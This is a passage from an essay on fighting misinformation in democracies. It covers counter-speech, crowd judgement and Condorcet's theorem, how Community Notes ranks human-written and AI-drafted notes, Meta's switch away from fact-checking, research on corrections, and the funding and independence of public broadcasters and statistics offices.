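How hard an answer is to check matters more than whether a person or a machine gave it. A voter can confirm a polling place on an official website in a minute, so relying on a chatbot for it is a small risk that she can easily remove. Fleming's claim is much harder to check. A chatbot can explain the equation in minutes and offer an objection to Fleming's use of it, which greatly reduces the hundreds of hours that Levy dreaded. But a reader who cannot follow the mathematics can judge the chatbot's objection no better than Fleming's original claim. She is now trusting the chatbot as another expert, and her best evidence about it is a test that somebody else has run and published.

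## Citizens correcting one another

A reader who cannot check a claim alone may live among people who can. One understands the equation, another drives past the airfield every morning, and a third remembers the same rumour from last year. Many defenders of the self-reliance view expect citizens who talk to one another to catch most falsehoods without help from the state, even if not every citizen is an expert.

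Brandeis's motto comes from *Whitney v. California*, a case about a woman convicted of helping to organise a communist party. The Supreme Court upheld her conviction, and Brandeis agreed with the result but not the reasoning. According to the National Constitution Center, his opinion became settled doctrine only in 1969. Since then, American governments have generally been able to restrict speech only if the speaker aims at immediate lawless action and is likely to cause it.

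In *Whitney v. California*, as reprinted by Milestone Documents, Brandeis wrote that more speech is the remedy "if there be time" to expose the falsehood through discussion, and he allowed repression in an emergency. People who quote him on more speech usually leave out the condition about time.

### What counter-speech needs

Counter-speech needs reach and trusted speakers as well as speed. Suppose that 100,000 people see the rumour that Taiwan's president has fled. A correction reaches 40% of them, half of those see it before they pass the rumour on, and half of that group trust whoever wrote it. The correction then works on 10,000 people, or one in ten. The three shares multiply, so even an excellent correction from a trusted speaker achieves little if it arrives after everyone has passed the rumour on.

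Even when people argue a question out, they may end up further from the truth. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes two ways this can happen. A mistaken minority may argue so well that the majority gives up a true belief, or a mistaken majority may use the debate to find better excuses for what it already thinks. Either way, the participants will believe that free discussion has worked, because it feels the same to them as when it does.

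The philosopher Maxime Lepoutre, whose work the same paper discusses, worries that a correction has to repeat the falsehood and may make it more memorable. He recommends "positive" counter-speech, which states the truth without mentioning the error, and wants people to use it before the error spreads. In Taiwan this might be a short film every July about where the armoured vehicle goes and why. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* adds that experts are often bad at this work, and gives the job to journalists, podcasters and civic groups, who know what a particular audience will find credible. That would help with trust, but counter-speech would then depend on people with the time and skill to do it, as well as on the freedom to speak.

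### When a majority is wiser than its members

The mathematical case for judging together comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Take 101 people voting on a yes-or-no question, each of whom is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

P = the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

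where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101.

| How the 101 people vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently, each right 55% of the time | 84% |
| Independently, each right 45% of the time | 16% |
| All copy one person, who is right 55% of the time | 55% |

When many people are each barely better than a coin toss, their majority is usually right because their mistakes mostly cancel out, but if each is slightly worse than a coin toss, the majority is reliably wrong. As with Goldman's disciples, copying removes the gain, and even partial copying removes much of it. In a village of 99 people where eleven opinion leaders each have eight followers who copy them, only eleven judgements are independent, and the majority is right 63% of the time instead of about 84%.

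In the headline experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, participants were right 68% of the time. If eleven independent judges were each that accurate, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time. But 68% is an average over easy and hard headlines. On a headline that fools most people, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Real judges also aren't independent, since people in the same party tend to watch the same channels and make the same mistakes.

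Experiments with real crowds have given mixed results. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) took 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each one, while 1,128 laypeople read only the headline and opening sentence. The average rating of a small crowd, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, agreed with the professionals about as well as the professionals agreed with one another, though this partly reflects how often professionals disagree. In *Moderating with the mob*, William Godel and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test, using 135 popular stories that both groups judged within 72 hours of publication. The crowds did not match the professionals, and did best when they included only people who knew a lot about politics. The subject also seems to affect how closely crowds agree with experts. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites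 research in which crowds' ratings of credibility were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of scientists.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

The largest attempt to put this into practice is Community Notes, which Twitter, now X, began as a pilot in 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers decide which notes the public sees. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), volunteers need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record to join. They start by rating other people's notes, and can write their own if their ratings tend to match those notes' eventual outcomes.

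Raters mark each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't count these as votes. A program looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings in this equation, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out:

predicted rating = general mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

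The general mean is the same for everyone. Leniency is a rater's tendency to call notes helpful whatever they contain. The program calculates the viewpoint numbers from the ratings alone, without information about parties. Raters who consistently agree get similar numbers, and in the United States the resulting scale largely follows the left-right divide. The product in brackets is positive when a rater and a note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The program also applies a penalty to large numbers, five times as heavy for quality as for viewpoint. It therefore explains a rating by viewpoint wherever it can and attributes only the remainder to the note's quality.

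A note with a quality score of 0.40 or more appears under the post for everyone, a threshold also given in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026). X's full system adds further checks to this core model, and a note effectively needs about ten ratings before it can appear, according to a paper by X's own team, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

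Two invented notes show how this differs from a vote. Note A corrects the date of an election, and Note B accuses a right-wing senator of lying about taxes. Suppose the general mean is 0.30, no rater is unusually lenient, and left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. For simplicity, the example ignores the penalties.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who call it helpful | 40 of 50 (80%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
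| Right-wing raters who call it helpful | 35 of 50 (70%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All raters who call it helpful | 75% | 82% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Note's quality | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Shown to the public | Yes | No |

For Note B, the equation gives 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.00 for a left-wing rater and 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.10 for a right-wing one, matching the ratings in the table. Note B would have won a simple vote because more of its supporters took part. But the program discounts their high ratings as expected from people on that side, so Note B falls well short of the threshold.

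This deals with part of the problem of copying. A thousand people who follow the same commentator add little to a note's quality score, whereas agreement between people who usually disagree is harder to explain by a shared source or bias. But the score measures agreement, so an accurate note can score the same as Note B if one side does not want to hear it.

Renée DiResta, who has researched rumours across several American elections, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). A right-wing influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating ballot counts in the Los Angeles mayoral election, and presented the changing numbers as proof of rigging. The news agency, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none reached the threshold.

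Organised groups can also vote down a note that has already been rated "helpful". Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a conspiracy channel on the messaging app Telegram with more than 160,000 subscribers. Its owner posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy seeking methamphetamine, and a note refuting it reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The owner asked subscribers to rate the note down, and about a day later it lost that status. The researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other.

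### Notes that AI drafts

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes. Anyone can run one, but it must first submit fifty trial notes that pass automatic checks that their links work and their wording is neither abusive nor opinionated. After that, the number of notes it can propose each day depends on how people rate them, from 50 at a net success rate of 10% up to 500 at 20%. Only human volunteers can rate notes, and they see a label on any that came from an AI.

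Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, one AI system run by X was writing 52% of all published notes. It used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes drafts that are doing badly. The number of notes published each day by all writers rose by 86% in a year. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had received only AI notes, so many of them would probably have had none otherwise.

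This makes Community Notes rather less of a conversation among citizens than it was. People still make the final decision, but they increasingly choose among notes written by the platform's own software. The system also discards drafts that raters seem unlikely to find helpful. This saves volunteers' time, but the filter would tend to discard accurate corrections of partisan rumours. Nobody outside the platform would notice, because rejected drafts never reach the raters.

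X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, experienced volunteers have been able to ask X's chatbot, Grok, to draft a note, which Grok then revises in response to ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions of these "collaborative" notes up to May. The suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median collaborative note had five raters, and most people who rated a first version didn't rate the second. However, three-quarters of the posts concerned had no other note.

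### Few notes, and often late

Most proposed notes never appear. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that around 11.5% do, close to the 9% that De and colleagues found for human writers. Some of the rest are bad notes or notes on posts that needed none, so a low figure isn't a failure in itself. The notes that do appear seem to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), who judged 97% of the Covid-19 vaccine notes they examined entirely accurate.

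Community Notes is weaker on coverage. Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard checked false claims about the vote and found that Community Notes had missed the vast majority, including some that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Elections are where Brandeis most wanted more speech, but they also divide people more than most subjects do, so one would expect a rule that requires agreement across viewpoints to do worst there.

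Notes reduce sharing when they do appear. Miller and colleagues cite an estimate by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues that reposts fall by 46% once a post has a note, and another by Yuwei Chuai and colleagues that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Users also become more likely to delete their posts after a note is added.

Delay greatly reduces these benefits. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that notes take more than 24 hours to appear on average. If a post has already had three-quarters of its reposts by then, cutting the remainder by 46% prevents less than 12% of the total. Slaughter and colleagues estimate a reduction of about that size over a post's whole life. In the summer of 2024, false claims about the man who had killed three children in Southport fed riots across England. The think tank Demos, whose findings appear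 in VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, concluded that notes were largely invisible to users during the riots. A riot is close to what Brandeis called an emergency, when there is no time for discussion to work.

AI may help here, since X's own system now writes the first note on 60% of the posts where both it and someone else write one. But these notes still have to wait for ratings.

### What replaced fact-checking at Meta

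Under the fact-checking programme that Meta ended in the United States, the company labelled posts that independent fact-checkers rated false and also showed them to fewer people. Meta has replaced the programme with notes modelled on X's, which appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In *Community Notes*, Meta says that it does not think it should be an arbiter of truth and that "the community" decides what gets written and rated. Fact-checkers still work for Meta in other countries.

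Stephan Mündges, who coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026) that a note doesn't reduce a post's reach, and counts this as a weakness. A defender of self-reliance could reasonably see it as an improvement, because Meta's old penalty was close to removal and kept readers from posts they might have wanted to judge for themselves, while a note leaves the post in place and adds counter-speech.

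A false post may not receive a correction at all. By September 2026, Meta had more than 1.4 million volunteer contributors in the United States, who had produced about 50,000 published notes in a year and a half. In the European Union, where fact-checking continued, Meta attached 49 million fact-check labels to content in 2025. Mündges compares these figures, but the label count includes automatic copies. Once a fact-checker had rejected a claim, software copied the label to every duplicate it found, whereas volunteers have to write and rate a new note for each post. The gap mostly reflects this copying, which Meta could in principle extend to notes.

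It is fairer to compare the two platforms on the same false claims. For *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026), Alexios Mantzarlis checked the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025, and found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is young, and that on a given day it labels twice as many posts as the fact-checkers did. Mantzarlis and Meta may both be right, since volunteers write about what interests them, which is often not what a professional would consider most important.

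For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (2026), Mantzarlis also collected 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms. About a quarter were about American politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had never let its fact-checkers flag, but many offered opinions or needless context instead of checking a fact.

When so few false posts get notes, readers learn almost nothing from the absence of one. Suppose that half the posts on some topic are false and that true posts never get notes. If one false post in five gets a note, as on X, a post without one has a 56% chance of being true. At Instagram's 3%, the chance is 51%, barely above the original 50%. Yet Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that participants thought false headlines without warnings were more accurate when other false headlines carried warnings than when none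 did.

Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its decisions, has given Community Notes conditional support. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board said that notes could improve public discussion if Meta provides enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation, but could be dangerous under repressive governments, during conflicts and in some elections. When Meta began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries in September 2026, the Board urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside them (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

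### What a correction does to belief

Even when a correction arrives in time and people read it, its effect on their beliefs tends to be modest. *Two Fault Lines* cites a review by Nathan Walter and colleagues of 30 studies, in which fact-checks made political beliefs more accurate by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. At that average, a randomly chosen person who had read a fact-check would hold a more accurate belief than a randomly chosen person who had not about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

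Single experiments have sometimes shown larger effects. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Reading a fact-check lowered belief in the falsehood by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while reading the falsehood had raised belief by less than 0.07. These results suggest that a correction can more than reverse the increase in belief, at least among people whom a researcher has asked to read it.

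The evidence on how long corrections work is less consistent. Most of the effects Porter and Wood found were still visible more than two weeks later. But John Carey and colleagues (2022), who tested fact-checks about Covid-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada, found that the improvement had faded by the next wave of their survey, even among people who had seen several fact-checks. People probably need to correct a recurring rumour each time it returns.

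For some years, many people thought that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave participants a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some participants also read a correction, and the conservatives among them became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed the weapons. This "backfire effect" became famous. It would be a problem for anyone who relies on counter-speech, because corrections would push the people who most need them further into error.

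Later researchers have mostly failed to find this backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people, choosing topics on which partisans should resist most, and concluded that backfire is at best rare. When they asked about Iraq's weapons in simpler words than the 2010 study had used, conservatives accepted the correction. Measurement seems to be part of the explanation, since the 2010 result came from a small subgroup and a complicated question. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that unreliable questions produce apparent backfires, because people who are unsure what a question means answer differently from one occasion to the next, and some of their answers will move away from the correction by chance. Nyhan now also thinks that backfire is too rare to explain why political misperceptions last, and attributes their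 persistence more to corrections wearing off and politicians repeating the claims.

The evidence is similar for Lepoutre's worry that a correction spreads the falsehood by repeating it. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2017) found that corrections worked better, if anything, when they reminded readers of the original error. Repetition could still do harm when someone first hears of a rumour through its correction, and stating the truth first has other advantages.

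A more persistent limit is that people can accept a correction without changing their attitudes or behaviour. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2020) showed Americans a fact-check of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign claims about rising crime. His supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs about crime, but liked him just as much. This need not be irrational, since a voter may support a candidate for many reasons besides the accuracy of one statistic. Still, evidence that corrections change beliefs isn't enough to show that they change votes or vaccination decisions.

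### Where the correctors get their facts

Professional fact-checkers and volunteers are less separate than Meta's switch from one to the other suggests. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues (2025) found that at least one note in twenty on X links to a professional fact-check, up to five times as many as earlier studies had reported. That count leaves out notes that cite a newspaper or a government website. Notes on posts that belonged to a wider misleading story, where a volunteer would otherwise have to do a lot of research, were about twice as likely as others to link to a fact-check. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* therefore treats the system as a hybrid of amateur and professional work.

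DiResta ran into the same dependence. The bot could draft a clear correction within minutes, but many state and local election websites block automated visitors, and officials often post their explanations on social media, where the bot cannot read them. It had to wait for a local reporter or fact-checker to publish the same information. There may be no published information about a new rumour. If a video seems to show an election worker doing something odd with a box of ballots, for example, somebody has to ring the county office and ask what was in the box.

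In 2020, a federal agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, did much of that work. Its Rumor Control website answered viral claims about marker pens and satellites while people were still sharing them. DiResta found it highly useful. President Trump dismissed the agency's director, Chris Krebs, soon after the election. Volunteers can still write and rate notes about ballot boxes, and a good rating system can still pick out the notes that both sides accept, but the volunteers need county staff who are free to tell them what was in the box.

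## Public institutions that supply reliable information

County staff can say what was in the ballot box because taxpayers pay them to keep track of it. A volunteer who corrects a rumour about the box gets the information free, and so does everyone who reads the correction. The capacity view generalises from such cases:

1. Citizens have a claim to judge public questions for themselves.
2. They cannot judge well without reliable information, most of which has to come from other people.
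3. Individuals and markets, left to themselves, supply too little of it.
4. A state that respects its citizens' judgement must therefore make sure that somebody supplies it.

Most defenders of self-reliance accept that citizens have a right to judge for themselves, and because people depend on others for knowledge, it is hard to deny that they need sources. But these defenders may still deny that the state must provide those sources, because a right to judge could be merely a right not to be stopped from judging. The right to vote requires more than that. A government that allowed everyone to vote but opened no polling stations would not be respecting the right, even though it stopped nobody. But only the government can open a polling station, while anyone can start a newspaper. If private newspapers supplied enough reliable information, the state could leave the job to them, so the case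 for public provision depends largely on whether markets fall short.

### Why markets supply too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. Malte Jauch explains in *The Dumbed-Down Discourse Dilemma* (2025) that investigative journalism comes close to being a public good. An investigation can take months, but once a newspaper publishes its findings, rivals can repeat them at almost no cost.

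Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, and an investigation by its newspaper into the town's water contracts would cost $200,000 but save each resident $5, or $500,000 in all. Other websites will summarise the story within the hour, so only 4,000 people will pay $5 to read the original. The newspaper would take in $20,000 and lose $180,000. A story about a celebrity's divorce might bring in the same $20,000 and cost $1,000, so the editor runs that instead. A tax of $2 per resident would pay for the investigation and leave everyone $3 better off.

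A better paywall would solve only part of the problem. When a resident reads about the contracts and helps to vote out the council, most of the benefit goes to her neighbours. As Downs pointed out, she gains almost nothing from her well-informed vote, so she will spend less on becoming informed than would be good for the town.

Advertising used to hide this weakness, because newspapers could pay reporters with money from car dealers and department stores. Much of that money has since moved online. Herzog (2022), in the manuscript of *Citizen Knowledge*, cites figures showing that two-thirds of American counties no longer have a daily paper, and that Google's advertising income in 2017 could have paid 300,000 reporters. But she does not idealise the old press. In 1938, the year Germany annexed part of Czechoslovakia, American newspapers gave more coverage to the racehorse Seabiscuit than to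 Roosevelt, Hitler or Mussolini.

The public-goods argument shows that markets will supply too little reliable information, but it doesn't show that a government will pay for the right kind. Charities and volunteers also supply some of what markets don't, though volunteers depend on records that someone else has to keep.

### Herzog on the marketplace of ideas

Herzog thinks markets are a misleading analogy for free discussion, which many people expect to separate truth from falsehood as competition separates good products from bad ones. Markets are good at giving different people different things, so buyers who like vanilla and buyers who like chocolate can both be satisfied. But whether a vaccine causes infertility has the same answer for everyone. In a market, a wrong answer can survive as long as it finds enough buyers, and competition will supply comfort or drama to any who want those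 more than truth.

The "marketplace of ideas" analogy doesn't rule out regulation, since real markets have laws against fraud. Neither Milton nor Mill used it, and Milton wrote that truth and understanding are "not such wares as to be monopolized and traded in". Herzog prefers to compare debate to a sporting contest, in which the players want to win but accept the rules and, if necessary, defeat. Courts and research institutes, where finding the truth matters most, have strict rules about who may speak when and how arguments must build on one another. Herzog admits that the sporting comparison is also too friendly, because it leaves out people who want to wreck the game. For example, tobacco companies paid the few scientists who doubted that smoking causes lung cancer, and delayed regulation for decades.

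These points weaken the claim that free discussion works best when left alone, but they have much less force against the claim that it is the only legitimate defence against misinformation. Herzog herself accepts that autonomy, democracy and toleration are good reasons to protect free speech.

Herzog calls her approach "democratic institutionalism". She asks which institutions people need in order to stay free and equal and govern themselves, and how to keep those institutions from threatening freedom. From the media, citizens need a shared space where they can follow the main issues, separate spaces where minorities can work out their own views, and journalists who hold powerful people to account. Her example of the media failing is Britain in the summer of 2019, when Brexit left hardly any room for news of an unusual rise in deaths and falling life expectancy.

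No single kind of outlet is likely to do all this. Journalists employed by the state may be too gentle with ministers, and those employed by a conglomerate too gentle with business. Herzog therefore wants a mixture of public and private media, supported by what the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg called "structural regulation", which includes limits on ownership, subsidies for minority media and money for public broadcasters. These measures set no rules about content, but a subsidy needs criteria, and an official who decides which newspapers are serious enough to qualify has some influence over what they print.

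### Open debate and disciplined expertise

A democracy lets everyone speak, but a medical journal must select what it prints to be useful. The legal scholar Robert Post distinguishes two values, democratic legitimation and democratic competence, to explain how a free society can have both open debate and selective journals.

A democratic government is legitimate only if everyone is free to take part in forming public opinion. Because the government has to respond to that opinion, it must not shape it by deciding what people may say. Post (2012) points out in *Understanding the First Amendment* that this is why American courts protect many false statements in public debate, although they routinely penalise misleading advertisements and bad medical advice.

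Citizens need access to reliable knowledge to take part competently in democracy. Producing that knowledge requires universities, journals and professions that separate good ideas from bad ones, which the government is not allowed to do in public debate.

Arena (2015), in a review of Post's *Democracy, Expertise, and Academic Freedom*, describes how Post applies the distinction to a dentist who thinks, contrary to her profession, that mercury fillings are dangerous. The constitution protects her if she says so in a newspaper, because she is taking part in public debate, but not if she tells a patient to have the fillings removed, because the patient is relying on her as a dentist.

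By the same reasoning, a public university can turn down a candidate, and a statistics office can reject a careless estimate, without censoring anyone. The candidate can still publish her views elsewhere. The state can therefore pay for expert judgement while leaving public debate open. Where the two values conflict within public debate, Post gives priority to legitimation, so his theory supports funding experts but not silencing people who ignore them.

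Arena doubts that the distinction works for every kind of expertise. Legal scholars have no agreed method comparable to those of the sciences, and much of their work is argument about political values, so it is unclear whether a professor of constitutional law is supplying knowledge or taking part in the debate. The same difficulty arises with economists, who can calculate an unemployment rate by published rules but can't use those rules to decide whether it is fair to accept that rate in exchange for lower inflation.

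### A right to be informed

Geffen (2025) proposes a legal right to reliable information in *Why we need a right to be informed*, written for the South African news organisation GroundUp. Patients already have a right to be informed about decisions that affect their health, and many countries require organisations to tell people how they use personal data. Geffen wants to extend this right to information generally, and to news in particular. He agrees with Milton that finding the truth requires free expression, but thinks free expression is not enough.

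In the existing cases, the surgeon clearly owes the information to the patient, and the company to the person whose data it holds. It is much less clear who owes a citizen the news. If the state has to ensure a supply of reliable reporting, the proposed right puts the conclusion of the capacity argument into legal form. If the right means that nobody may mislead the public, the state would have to restrict false speech to enforce it, which would conflict with democratic legitimation.

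European law already includes something like the milder version. According to a chapter in Krotoszynski, Koltay and Garden's *Theoretical Approaches to the Disinformation Problem* (2025), states that are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights may have a duty to support a variety of media. American free speech law imposes no such duty, and on some interpretations it forbids such support.

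### Keeping the government at arm's length

A public source is of little use if ministers can dictate what it publishes. The usual remedy is for politicians to set up and pay for an institution while other people control its daily work.

In Britain, a royal charter guarantees the BBC's editorial independence. The current charter expires at the end of 2027, after a term longer than most governments can expect to last. Households that watch live television pay a licence fee, so the BBC does not have to ask Parliament for its main income every year. These protections are incomplete because ministers set the fee, negotiate the next charter and choose the chair of the BBC's board. In 2023 the chair, Richard Sharp, resigned after an inquiry found that he had failed to declare his connection to a loan for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who had appointed him.

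A British law passed in 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the Office for National Statistics and answers to Parliament instead of to a minister. Statisticians decide what to publish and when, and in 2017 the Office stopped showing its figures to ministers before releasing them. Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy. In October 2023 the Office suspended some of its main employment estimates because only about 17% of the people selected for its survey were taking part. But it published the response rates, so outsiders could see how weak the figures had become.

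The American system put an extra layer between politicians and programmes. Congress paid the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit body it established in 1967. As Nieman Reports explains in *With Cuts to Federal Funding, How Will Public Media in the U.S. Survive?*, CPB distributed most of the money to about 1,500 radio and television stations, which paid the national networks NPR and PBS for programmes. This meant Congress could not simply cut the budget of a network it disliked. But CPB depended entirely on federal money, according to Poynter's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close after Congress pulls funding* (2025).

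In May 2025 President Trump, who accused NPR and PBS of left-wing bias, ordered an end to all their federal funding. The networks and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) challenged the order as illegal, but Congress then took back about $1.1 billion it had set aside for CPB over two years, as WHYY reports in *The CPB, the agency that spawned NPR, PBS and modern public media*. The vote was largely along party lines, according to Michigan Public's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting says it's shutting down* (2025).

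CPB announced on 1 August 2025 that it would close, and in January 2026 it moved to dissolve itself completely (CJR, *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means*, 2026). It explained that if it had continued without funding, it "could have become vulnerable to future political manipulation or misuse" (Washington Examiner, *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting*). As an extra layer between politicians and broadcasters, CPB had made it harder to punish a single network, but it could not stop politicians from withdrawing the money for the whole system.

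On the day CPB announced its closure, Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A few hours earlier, the bureau had reported weak job growth and lowered its estimates for the previous two months by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump called the figures rigged but offered no evidence. The post's four-year term did not prevent him from dismissing her early.

### Do people judge better where institutions are better?

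*Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 19,037 people in 19 democracies in April and May 2022. Participants rated ten claims about Russia's war against Ukraine, which varied in whether they were true and whether they favoured Russia. Participants' sensitivity, the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, averaged 61.5%. Guessing would give 50%. National averages ranged from 56% in Greece to 63% in Switzerland.

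The table compares people at the top and bottom of each scale, such as those who relied on newspapers "very often" and those who never did, with the other factors held constant.

| Factor | Difference in sensitivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Newspapers | +1.6 |
| Television news | +0.3 (no clear link) |
| Social media | 0.0 (no clear link) |
| News from messaging apps | −1.6 |
| Formal education | +2.5 |
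| Interest in politics | +3.3 |
| Sympathy with Russia's position on the war | −4.2 |

Newspaper readers ordered more pairs correctly, but fewer than two more in every hundred. Watching television news had no clear link with sensitivity. The survey did not record whether people watched public or commercial channels, so the average could mask a benefit from good public broadcasting.

Press freedom also had no clear link with people's overall ability to tell true claims from false ones. People in countries with a freer press were better at this when the claims were pro-Russian, but they were also more inclined to reject pro-Russian claims whether or not they were true. Gehle and colleagues suggest that politicians and journalists in those countries mostly agreed in criticising Russia. Their audiences may have learned what to think about this war without becoming better judges of news in general.

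Research that separates public from commercial broadcasters is more encouraging. Public media offer more news programmes and better opportunities to learn about politics, according to a summary by Toril Aalberg that Herzog cites. They also seem to influence private channels, which are more likely to carry political news where a public broadcaster exists. This makes people more likely to come across such news without looking for it. In a comparison of several countries, Stuart Soroka and colleagues (2013) found that people who watched public television news knew more about current affairs than people who watched commercial news. The benefit varied between broadcasters, and seemed to depend partly on their legal independence and how much of their funding was public.

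None of this establishes that good institutions make people better judges. People who can already tell true claims from false ones may prefer newspapers. Gehle and colleagues allowed for education and interest in politics, but they questioned each person only once, so they could not tell whether reading newspapers came before or after good judgement. Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret, because countries with a free press and a well-funded broadcaster also tend to be rich and have good schools, and these influences are difficult to separate with only 19 countries. The American cuts may eventually provide better evidence, if researchers can compare areas that lost a station with similar areas that kept one.

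Sensitivity may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a statistics office can help people who judge no better than before by putting accurate figures into circulation. The even-handed reader described earlier judged equally well in both settings, but held far fewer false beliefs where most claims were true. The capacity view needs evidence about what information reaches people as much as evidence about their skill in judging it, and the survey did not examine what reaches them.

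### Taxing people who prefer gossip

Jauch doubts that a liberal state is entitled to spend much on improving public discourse, even if the spending works. A state forces people to pay taxes, so it owes them reasons for its spending that everyone can accept, whatever their idea of a good life. Philosophers call this requirement liberal neutrality. Some people are happy with gossip and gut feeling. If the state taxes them to fund vouchers for high-quality journalism, they can complain that it favours people with more studious tastes.

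He thinks some ways of improving public discourse are compatible with neutrality, including public schools, press freedom and some controls on disinformation, because everyone has an interest in education and in not being manipulated. He also criticises concentrated media ownership, and wages so low that people have no time for politics. He has doubts about spending beyond these basics, and considers two ways to justify it.

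One argument for these institutions appeals to democracy. Jauch replies that democracy requires only the opportunity to be well informed, which people have if some good news outlets are affordable. He borrows a comparison from the political scientist John Zaller. Residents don't have to patrol their neighbourhood every night if a loud fire alarm will wake them. Likewise, the media can report trivia most of the time, as long as they cover real scandals prominently enough for people to notice. Parties, unions and businesses will also alert the public when their own interests are in danger.

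The other justification appeals to authenticity, or living by goals one would endorse after informed reflection. Jauch imagines a man, Bernd, who devotes his life to a conspiracy theory and dies without discovering that it is false. Bernd's life seems to have gone worse because of his mistake, and better public discourse would make such mistakes rarer. But some reasonable people would rather live by instinct than by careful reflection, so a neutral state cannot base its spending on the ideal of authenticity.

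If citizens rely on "fire alarms" to alert them to problems, someone still has to find those problems. That takes slow investigation, which markets under-supply, so fire alarms are less of an alternative to public funding than they seem. Interest groups do raise alarms, but they also raise many false ones, which makes the true ones less informative. Jauch responds that people can allow for a group's known agenda, but people who do so will also doubt the group when it is right. Where no local newspaper exists, even the opportunity to be well informed may require public funding.

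Jauch's own account of journalism as a public good suggests a more direct reply. A man who reads only gossip still has to pay for water. If reporters discover that the council is overpaying its water contractor, he saves his $5 without reading the story. He also gains from accurate employment figures, which central banks use to set the interest rates that affect his mortgage. So the benefits of all this spending aren't limited to people who enjoy serious journalism.

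The reply does not apply to everything that public broadcasters do. NPR's chief executive, Katherine Maher, estimated that public stations account for 96% of the classical music on American radio (Fortune, 2025). That may be a good reason to support them, but someone who dislikes classical music gains little from those broadcasts. The neutrality objection is therefore a better argument for limiting what public broadcasters do with taxpayers' money than for abolishing them.

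### Distrust and capture

Even an excellent public source does little good if people don't believe it. In a chapter of the volume by Krotoszynski and colleagues, Post describes the spread of false information as a symptom of the loss of authorities whom the public trusts to tell truth from fiction. He warns that suppressing the objections of people who distrust experts will deepen their distrust. Public institutions that only supply information avoid this danger, but they still have to persuade people that they report it honestly.

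The effect of distrust depends on what people suspect. Suppose an honest statistics office is right 90% of the time about whether the economy is growing or shrinking, while a captured office always reports growth. Suppose also that growth and decline are equally likely before the report appears.

| Reader's confidence that the office is honest | Chance of growth after a report of growth | Chance of decline after a report of decline |
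|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 63% | 90% |
| 10% | 52% | 90% |

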